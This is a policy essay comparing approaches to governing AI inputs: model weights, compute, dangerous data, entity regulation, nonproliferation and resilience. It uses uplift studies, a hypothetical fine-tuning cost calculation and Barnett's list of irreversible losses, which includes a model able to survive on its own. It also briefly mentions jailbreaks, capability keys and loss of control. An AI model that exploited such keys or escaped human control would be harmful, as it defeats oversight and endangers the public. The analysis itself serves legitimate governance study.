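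Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, which could help others judge how hard the problem is and whether to attempt it. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard. The statement unavoidably creates one too, by confirming that the weaknesses exist.

Anthropic had treated similar findings very differently in July, when it published two new attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One targeted HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other targeted a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so publication helped cryptographers without exposing anyone. Whether a result like this is dangerous depends on who relies on the broken method, and officials can't learn that from the AI model.

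Secrecy may not last long, because two companies found weaknesses independently within months, though access to enough compute may still be a barrier to finding more. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause it. The NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A pause would reduce how much dangerous information could leak, but defenders would also learn of weaknesses later.

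### Whether overlap matters in a checklist

Kembery calls SHADOW, his list of five developments, "a tool for beginning a conversation", and accepts that the lines between the developments may shift. He doesn't say the same of the three targets, but a defender could. Duplication does little harm when the aim is to find risks. An official who sees distributed training under three headings is less likely to forget it, and listing weights twice draws attention to a danger that a simple release test could miss.

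Duplication causes more trouble when officials start to write rules. Two of them could agree to "govern algorithms" while one wants a license for exporting weights and the other wants researchers to delay publishing their papers. These measures burden different people and require different laws, so the two officials would have agreed on very little.

The heading of algorithms can mislead because it groups distillation with the transfer of model weights. In September 2026, three US agencies urged AI companies to protect their models from distillation. In November, the Commerce Department formally deleted its export category for model weights. The two decisions can be consistent, whether or not deleting the category was wise, because export controls on weights cover transfers of the file, which distillers never obtain. Grouping both decisions under algorithms makes the government seem to have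 tightened and loosened the same policy within two months.

The defense of overlap doesn't excuse the gaps, because a checklist doesn't help people remember what it leaves out. For Kembery's purpose, the most serious omission is deployment, since a careless operator can cause severe harm with a model even if its weights are secure, its compute is visible and nobody has tampered with it. Adding deployment to the list would be easy. Fixing the overlaps would require stating, beside each target, who has to act, what they have to do and by when. For a new method of distributed training, the entry under information would have the developer review the method before publication, and the entry under compute would have officials set up a chip registry before people begin to use it.

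## How to choose among the three targets

A regulator has limited staff, money and political support, and can't pursue all three targets with equal force. Kembery doesn't rank them. He does raise the considerations that a ranking would need, in different parts of the dissertation, and together they make seven tests:

| Test | What to measure | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift to harmful users | How much more often people succeed at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, when they have the access in question | Varies by model |
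| Uplift to beneficial users | The same comparison for researchers, companies and defenders | Varies by model |
| Visibility | The share of the activity that officials would notice, and how often they would raise a false alarm | Large amounts of compute |
| Number of actors | How many people or companies officials would have to watch, including owners of old models and chips | Unreleased weights |
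| Enforceability across borders | How much of the activity is abroad, and what a government can withhold from countries that don't cooperate | Chips |
| Reversibility | How much access someone could withdraw later, how quickly, and whether the harm would then stop | Weights and methods, before publication |
| Cost to liberty | How many innocent people a rule affects, and what they have to reveal or give up | Unreleased weights, at least for privacy |

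Unreleased weights do well on visibility because only a few developers hold them. Decentralized compute and dangerous inputs do badly, which is partly why Kembery worries about them. A target can therefore be important and still be a poor place to act. Uplift measures how much is at stake, and the other tests measure how much harm a rule would prevent and what burdens it would impose.

The number of actors also affects how much monitoring infringes on liberty. Suppose a compute marketplace has 100,000 customers, one of whom is planning an attack. If a monitoring system catches 95 percent of attackers but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, officials would have to investigate about 5,000 innocent people to have a good chance of finding the attacker. With a dozen large companies, the same error rate would produce less than one false alarm on average.

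### Marginal uplift and marginal risk

Marginal uplift compares people who have some new form of access with similar people who have only what is already available:

uplift = success rate with the new access − success rate without it

Uplift is the difference that access to weights, anonymous compute or a capability key makes to someone's chance of success, so the measure works for all three targets. Researchers often report a ratio instead of a difference, which can mislead when success is rare. Someone whose chance rises from one in a million to four in a million is four times as likely to succeed but will still almost certainly fail.

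Researchers also use "uplift" to mean helpful gains, harmful gains or both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead. For example, researchers could refer to the effect of a particular chatbot, compared with internet search, on how often undergraduates manage to grow cells.

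Marginal risk is a broader idea, because it also takes defenses into account. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
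4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The six could still have been right, but they weren't enough to show that open-weight models had made society less safe. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organizations still don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, though doing so is part of the first step.

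The method produced opposite results in two test cases. Open-weight image models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software already existed, but a fine-tuned model let people with no skill make such images of a specific person, and it could run on a phone. For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low. Attackers already had good tools, nobody had shown that they were successfully using open-weight models for this, and defenders could run the same searches and fix the flaws they found.

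The second answer depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them. By autumn 2026, an open-weight model could cheaply turn published software fixes into working attacks. Exploiting a known flaw differs from finding a new one, but the change shows how quickly a judgment about marginal risk can go out of date.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it can't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Kembery asks for estimates of both kinds of uplift, which would account for the benefits but not the unknown dangers.

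### Kembery's requirements and his rule

According to Kembery, every proposal in his dissertation depends on three things. Policymakers need estimates of how much each level of access helps malicious and well-meaning people, under different assumptions about where the technology is going. They also need to understand what the people affected value in order to make trade-offs. And developers need enough security to protect what they decide to withhold. Even with excellent estimates and wide public support for keeping a model private, a company can't do so if someone steals the weights.

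Security is the easiest of the three to start with, because a developer can improve it without waiting for research on uplift or agreement about values. Securing a model also leaves the developer free to publish it later.

As long as the estimates are poor, Kembery would rely on his rule of moving fast where actions are reversible and slowing down or pausing where they could cause irreversible harm. A developer can follow this rule without precise figures for uplift.

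Developers have drawn different conclusions from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, recommends more conservative warning levels for models whose weights a company plans to publish. A closed model can have a higher warning level because its host's safeguards, if they work, reduce the risk. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI responded to irreversibility differently before publishing gpt-oss, by putting more emphasis than in its earlier releases on how much the model added to existing ones. Irreversibility always makes publication harder to justify under the first approach, while the second can make it easier to justify if a competitor has already released a similar model.

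A weakness of the rule is that a reversible decision can have irreversible effects. A developer can close a customer's account in seconds, but can't retrieve data the customer used the model to steal. The companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude kept the answers they had collected. API access is therefore reversible only if the developer notices misuse before it does lasting damage.

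Caution can cause irreversible harm too. A patient may die while a useful medical model awaits approval, and a hospital may lose its records because it couldn't get a tool for finding flaws in its software. Governments also find it hard to dismantle some of the systems they build, and Kembery himself says the danger of locking in an AI governance regime should be taken seriously. A permanent register of everyone who rents computing power should pass the same reversibility test as a model release.

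### Which error to prefer

When evidence is thin, policymakers have to decide whether to presume a model is safe or dangerous until someone proves otherwise. Kembery calls this the problem of inductive risk, citing the philosopher Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Douglas took the term from Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

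Her main example is research on whether chemicals called dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so a toxicologist has to decide how large a difference between treated and untreated animals counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. Until then, the right standard depends on how bad each error would be.

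Douglas thinks that people use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but that values can't replace evidence. Wanting a chemical to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

A short calculation shows what this means for a model release. Let p be the probability that publishing the weights would cause serious harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit lost by withholding a model that was safe. Withholding has the lower expected cost when:

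p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (B + H)

If the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the developer should withhold the model whenever the probability of harm is above 1 percent. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about publication because they have different views of how large the harm and the benefit would be.

The calculation also partly supports Kembery's rule. A developer that withholds a safe model for six months and then reconsiders loses only six months of benefit. If that is a tenth of B, the cutoff falls to about 0.1 percent. But if a competitor will publish an equally capable model in six months anyway, publishing now would only bring the harm forward. That makes H smaller too, which weakens the case for waiting.

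Douglas disagrees with philosophers who say that scientists should report the evidence and leave such choices to whoever uses it. Douglas argues that scientists make many of these choices before anyone else sees the results, when they select a method or decide which data to trust. A company's AI testers likewise decide which score would count as dangerous and how hard to push the model to reach it, and outsiders may see only that the model passed. Kembery's second requirement, an understanding of what people value, matters here because the public bears most of the harm if the testers are wrong.

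### Losses that governments can't undo

Barnett ranks dangers by whether a government could recover from them. His aim is to preserve the option of restraint: if major governments someday decide that AI development has become too dangerous, they should still be able to stop it. He doesn't ask them to stop it now. He lists 15 ways they could lose the option:

| Could a government recover? | Ways to lose the option |
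|---|---|
| Yes | Developers defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces an agreement |
| With difficulty | Existing chips spread untracked; new chip production spreads untracked; distributed training improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change for the worse |
| Almost never | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or heavier inference get around compute limits; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive on its own |

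Most of what Kembery calls algorithms falls in the last row, and decentralized compute falls mainly in the middle row. This is a reason to address weights and training methods before they spread, even though chips are easier to count. Barnett doesn't list capability keys separately, but his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that someone could modify to make dangerous, so a developer would have to consider possible keys before release.

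The losses also make one another worse. If many chips are untracked, improvements in distributed training become more dangerous because there is more hidden hardware to use them on. Better algorithms reduce the amount of hidden hardware someone needs. Barnett identifies eight losses that could lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, two of which are themselves reversible. For example, a state that refuses inspections this year could admit inspectors next year, but a dangerous model trained in the meantime would still exist. Officials applying Kembery's rule would therefore have to consider what might follow from a decision as well as the decision itself.

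Barnett thinks nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early and prefers false alarms to missed dangers. This argument is persuasive for measures that impose little burden, such as finding out where large stocks of chips are. It is less persuasive for burdensome measures, because a government that can't say where the danger begins could use the same argument for almost any restriction.

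One of Barnett's proposals for decentralized compute is to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies. Officials would have fewer places to watch, and small buyers would keep access to computing power. But a hospital or law firm that wanted its own chips to keep patient or client data private would lose some of that privacy.

### One model at three stages

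The following model is hypothetical and its numbers are only illustrative. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Suppose that the finished model is harmless, but that fine-tuning it on a particular set of 100 million tokens would give it a dangerous skill. The fine-tuning takes:

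6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tuning takes a hundred thousand times less compute than the original training. On H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, the original training would take about 4.2 million chip-hours and the fine-tuning about 42. At $2 per chip-hour, the original training would cost about $8 million and the fine-tuning about $80.

| Target | Before training | After training, before release | After release of the weights |
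|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Moderate: the developer can change or cancel the project | Strong: the developer can test the model, secure the file and choose who gets access | Almost none |
| Decentralized compute | Weak: the run needs a large data center | Weak, unless someone steals the file | Weak: the fine-tuning is too small to notice |
| Dangerous inputs | Strong: the developer can filter the training text | Strong: the developer can control fine-tuning and block jailbreaks | Strong only if the dangerous data is hard to get |

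Before training, ordinary oversight of large data centers is more effective than any rule for anonymous marketplaces. A customer using 4.2 million chip-hours would stand out in a cloud company's records. Training the model over the internet instead would take about 12 times as much compute as the largest such run known in late 2025. But that much compute wouldn't trigger the EU's extra duties, so officials would need another reason to investigate.

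The best time to act is between training and release, because the developer can test the finished model and can still recover anything it has lost.

After release, protection depends on how hard it is to obtain the 100 million tokens. If they come from experiments that took years and cost millions of dollars, restricting the data could still stop most people. If anyone could assemble them from public websites in a weekend, none of the three targets offers much protection, and governments would have to rely on defenses outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

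Changing one assumption can make a target viable again. If the dangerous skill required 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the job would take about 42,000 chip-hours and cost about $83,000. A marketplace that identified its heavy users could detect a job of that size.

### When no target is enough

In the worst case, the model is so small and the capability key so widely known that almost anyone could cause a catastrophe with an ordinary computer. Kembery connects this case with the idea of a vulnerable world from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019).

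Building a nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where it takes only glass, metal and a battery. Keeping the method secret would fail because other physicists would rediscover it, and so would removing the materials, because they are everywhere.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent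 of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive group. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, more than 80 would remain.

Bostrom considers controls on information at best a stopgap, and controls on materials useless once the ingredients are common. Information and materials correspond closely to Kembery's dangerous inputs and decentralized compute. For a general solution to easy mass destruction, Bostrom looks to extremely effective preventive policing. In his most vivid example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person per year, this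 would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. He describes what a world with easy mass destruction would need, but he largely sets aside the dangers of mass surveillance and does not claim that the benefits outweigh them.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Kembery thinks AI is unlikely to produce a vulnerable world. He expects risks to build up gradually through many people's decisions, more like climate change than a nuclear bomb, which would give developers and the public a chance to change course.

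That chance matters, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's worry, because how easy it is to build a terrible weapon depends partly on facts of nature that no developer controls. People can choose what to research first, and Bostrom favors slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This could give people time to build defenses, but it won't solve the problem if an adequate defense is much harder to build than the weapon.

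### Whether uplift estimates can guide policy

One objection to Kembery's first requirement, estimates of uplift, is that even careful studies produce figures too uncertain to use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Two studies of novices in biology found very different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading AI models without some of the usual safeguards, and half could use only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. Combining results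 from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

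The results don't contradict each other, because answering a hard question and keeping cells alive are different tasks. But an official who read only one study could misjudge the danger. The intervals are also wide. Suppose 1,000 people tried to make a dangerous virus and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The expected number of successes would be 0.1. If the interval from the laboratory trial applied to them, AI could change that number to anything from 0.07 to 0.26.

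Even a single result can be read differently depending on which error one fears more. In the laboratory trial, 68.8 percent of the group with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. The p-value was 0.059, so the difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent threshold. It would be significant at a 10 percent threshold, but that threshold produces more false alarms. When Hong and colleagues looked only at people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant at the 5 percent threshold.

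Trials are also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Open-weight models have often caught up with closed ones in about that time, so by the time a trial of a closed model is published, people may already be able to download a similar model. Both studies used models from the middle of 2025, and today's are much stronger.

These problems are serious, but an uncertain estimate can still rule out some effect sizes. The laboratory trial makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely for those models and tasks. Researchers can also learn where people get stuck, which *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats as more useful than a single yes-or-no answer. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents.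 Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A government could use findings like these to decide which biological supplies to protect, even if it couldn't estimate the overall danger.

Precise estimates of uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone cause harm, matter most when a developer is deciding whether to publish a powerful model's weights. A company doesn't need them before it improves its security or offers limited access that it can withdraw. If plausible estimates range from negligible to catastrophic, more research is valuable, and the developer can keep the weights private while researchers do it.

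## Other ways to decide where governance should act

Kembery's triad lists what to control, but not who should control it. For example, a developer can keep its weights private while researchers study the risks, but only if it chooses to or a government can force it to. Other writers start with the people who cause a harm or could prevent it, and some doubt that governments should restrict AI's inputs at all.

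### A map of harms and actors

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) worry that calling them all "AI legislation" obscures how little these bills have in common. Colorado's law on biased automated decisions and California's SB 53 on catastrophic risks both count as landmark AI laws, so a legislator might wrongly conclude that one big AI bill would be enough.

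Another approach is to pair each harm with the actor best placed to prevent it. There are six kinds of harm: misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. The actors fall into seven groups, ordered from AI's inputs to its use: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms that connect AI to the outside world, and end users.

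The argument for this approach is that each group knows and can do different things. A chip maker can't tell medical research from weapons research, so rules for chips are blunt. A company that deploys an application knows much more about how people use it. But a court can't easily punish an anonymous user or a foreign government, and in those cases *Mapping AI Policy* favors acting on chips and cloud computing.

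Suppose someone legally downloads a model, uses it to plan a poisoning, orders the chemicals from an online marketplace and hires a courier through a gig-work app. None of this requires a jailbreak, a capability key or anonymous compute, so Kembery's targets offer little help. Curl and Rozenshtein call such marketplaces and apps the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. A marketplace could verify who buys certain chemicals, and gig workers could have a right to refuse suspicious jobs without penalty. But screening would have to be narrow, because a platform that checked a billion transactions and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag a million honest ones.

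The map is less useful for capability keys. Its section on data suppliers deals mainly with privacy, copyright and bias, and someone who posts a recipe for fine-tuning a model isn't a data supplier in the usual sense. An official working through the map's seven groups could easily overlook such recipes, which Kembery's list explicitly includes.

Curl and Rozenshtein say they don't advocate specific policies, but they recommend strengthening defenses rather than restricting attackers where possible. They admit that their criteria conflict. Encouraging open-weight models, for example, reduces the concentration of power but makes rules harder to enforce. They don't say how much weight each criterion deserves, so two officials could apply the same criteria and choose opposite policies.

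### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Its sample legal text sets an illustrative threshold, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

Some critics think any rule that depends on a model's properties will age badly. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, yet it could beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. It is also unclear whether a developer should count compute from a training run that failed and had to restart, or whether all later use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after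 release.

A law could refer to dangerous capabilities directly, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them. A company that tested its model thoroughly and found a danger would come under the law, while a competitor that tested less would not.

Rules for particular applications, which Mueller prefers, also have problems. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

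Some writers compare AI developers to banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after selling it, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators therefore supervise the whole bank.

Regulating companies works better than the triad when the danger comes from how a developer combines its systems. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a powerful AI agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they could be dangerous even if the company releases neither. Kembery's access policies cover what outsiders can do with a model, whereas a regulator supervising the company could examine how its staff and systems use all its models.

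Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works much worse for a person who spends $80 fine-tuning a downloaded model, far below the sample threshold of $1 billion. They concede that it will be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become highly dangerous. Governments might then consider strict rules on who may possess a model, but these would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, though they support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

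They worry less about evasion. A company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. A sham split would also be easy to spot, because the United States has only five to ten such developers.

Policymakers must decide what to require as well as whom to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from regular disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. ARI complains that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Lawfare describes a possible remedy that the US executive branch is considering, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal its decisions to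 a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The danger is that the industry would write rules to suit itself, which makes the supervising agency's independence important.

### The nonproliferation plan

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from threats to national security and sort policies mainly by adversary. They argue that rival powers can deter one another, but that terrorists and small hostile states are less predictable, so governments should limit what those groups can obtain.

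This nonproliferation plan has three parts, which resemble Kembery's targets:

| Part of the plan | Main measures | Closest of Kembery's targets | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Licenses for chip sales, inspections, chips that lock if someone moves them | Decentralized compute | Covers advanced chips everywhere, but not ordinary personal hardware |
| Information security | Staff vetting, limits on access to weights and research ideas, a ban on releasing the most dangerous weights | Algorithms | Doesn't try to keep weights from rival superpowers |
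| AI security | Filters, identity checks, government tests of safeguards, liability for developers | Dangerous inputs | Covers loss of control as well as jailbreaks, but not capability keys for downloaded models |

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately choose not to guard against superpowers. They say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would send talent abroad. They also think that publishing weights that could help people build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a rival state stealing them, because terrorists are more likely to use such weapons. They therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

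One approach bases restrictions on whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. It would let technologies that favor defenders spread widely and restrict those that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe, including AI that helps with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Under this approach, it is debatable whether to restrict technologies that favor attackers but cause only local harm.

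The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues improves most clearly on Kembery's triad when another great power is building a system that could let it dominate everyone else. Kembery's targets would do little to stop a government with its own data centers and scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They suggest inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial data center by mistake. These threats are meant to prevent war, but they could still start one if a government misjudges what another is building.

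The plan offers little help when someone discovers a capability key for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, because the plan's controls come too late or don't reach a user's own machine. Kembery would at least ask whether anyone could restrict the data or instructions.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that terrorists may use AI to cause mass harm but rejects long-term nonproliferation as the solution. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced developers are doing, and it stays expensive. A fixed-capability target is a particular skill, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and it keeps getting cheaper to achieve.

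Preventing misuse usually means controlling a fixed capability, which leads to the ever-wider monitoring that Mueller warned about. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons need less uranium every year, until governments have to monitor anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defenses:

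buffer = date of wide availability − date of the first clear forecast

For example, suppose researchers forecast a new hacking ability six months before the first closed model has it, and open-weight models catch up six months after that. The buffer is then 12 months. Delaying the publication of weights by three months would extend it to 15 months, as would forecasting the ability three months earlier. Better forecasting is more attractive because it restricts nobody.

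During the buffer, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, plan for recovery after large cyberattacks, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner only sketches these measures and says she isn't an expert in either field. She said in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, which would mean more than a year of it has passed.

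This is better guidance than the triad when a government can't stop a capability from spreading but can see it coming, and worse when the forecast fails. Toner acknowledges that a new technique might suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking. Such a technique is a capability key in Kembery's sense, and it could end the buffer at once. Toner also excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control, where she is much less confident that people could adapt in time.

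### The objection from concentrated power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal-risk method, go further than Toner. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation, arguing that it is hard to enforce and would make society less safe in the long run.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about enforcement starts from the same falling costs and spreading knowledge that led Kembery to look for more things to control. They add that criminals can ignore licensing rules, and they expect each new control to be harsher than the ones that failed before it.

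They also object to what happens if the controls succeed. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, most applications will rely on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for a similar reason. Only those companies' employees would have the deep access that some safety research needs. And if someone leaked the weights anyway, the public would be less prepared because everyone had relied on the controls.

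There is a political danger too. Curl and Rozenshtein cite legal scholar Tim Wu, who argues that concentrated industries gain the lobbying power to capture their regulators. They also warn that officials who can cut off a company's computing power might use that threat against companies the government dislikes. Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk among its worrying examples of state control.

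These objections apply to some input controls much more than others. A company that protects its own weights doesn't stop anyone else from building a model, but requiring a license to publish weights might. The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would exempt small competitors. Spreading power out also has drawbacks, since competing developers may cut corners on safety and regulators have more companies to watch.

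Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their defenses mostly apply where an attack would land. Email filters and secure browsers stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and controls on dangerous biological materials work the same way. They sort their proposals into four groups:

- Protect institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets.
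- Build the ability to respond, through research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government.
- Prepare specific protections, including early warning systems, incident reports and help for defenders who adopt AI.
- Promote competition among developers and regulators, partly through open-weight models.

They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. They admit that the last could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Being ready to change course is a weak safeguard for open-weight models, because a government can't recall weights that have been released.

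The follow-up gives examples of societies adapting to powerful tools, such as programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. These programs have been free for years, and they became mainly defensive tools because software companies have better access to their own systems than attackers do and paid for much of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

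They also explain why governments neglect resilience. A president can restrict AI companies with one order, but strengthening thousands of hospitals and utilities takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. This is also a problem for their own proposal, which depends on that slow work. If governments can't do it, the proposal may fail just as nonproliferation would.

### When attackers keep the advantage

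Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders will catch up quickly in every field. Many viruses still have no cure, and an engineered one could spread before anyone developed a vaccine. Infrastructure companies sometimes leave known software flaws unpatched for years because their systems can't stop running or the original supplier has gone out of business. Missile defense is a discouraging precedent, since the United States invested heavily in the Strategic Defense Initiative during the Cold War but never built a reliable shield against nuclear attack.

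GLM-5.3 could cheaply build attacks from published browser fixes, which partly supports them, although Lambert saw signs in 2026 that defenders were also patching more. AI may favor defenders of software that updates automatically but attackers of old industrial equipment, so a single answer for "cybersecurity" is too coarse to guide policy.

Defenders need time even where they can win. If a hospital network takes 24 months to replace its old systems, the 15-month buffer in the earlier example would leave it exposed for nine months. Input controls can shorten that gap if governments use the delay to build defenses. Buchanan made the same point about a lead in compute.

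These proposals agree more than their titles suggest. Toner supports keeping new capabilities private for a while, but understood Hendrycks and colleagues to want indefinite nonproliferation. The April 2025 version of *Superintelligence Strategy* says that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution, but that it gives policymakers time to increase resilience. Her worry is still reasonable, because the paper's proposed ban on releasing the most dangerous weights has no end date. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help defenders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems, and one that becomes more important as the number of developers grows.

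### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers can investigate. They can measure how long open-weight models take to catch up, how quickly hospitals install fixes, and whether a given tool helps attackers or defenders more. Inspectors can test a tracking system by trying to smuggle chips past it. The findings might persuade Hendrycks and colleagues to relax a restriction, or Narayanan and Kapoor to accept one.

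Whether people could lose control of advanced AI is also a factual question, but nobody can settle it with a survey or a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control as one of three main threats. The answer strongly affects whether it is wise to encourage many independent developers.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who cares more about preventing a rare catastrophe could accept all their factual claims and still support an 18-month ban on publishing certain weights. People also differ over who should bear the burden. A ban restricts developers and honest users, while resilience costs taxpayers money and leaves victims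 unprotected if the defenses come late.

Using probabilities involves both facts and values. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of catastrophic risk lack any sound basis and often differ by orders of magnitude. If so, a developer can't rely on a rule to withhold a model when the chance of harm exceeds 1 percent. But a government that allows publication is also acting on a judgment about the danger, whether or not it states a number. Their principle therefore mainly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict.

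### One open-weight model released abroad

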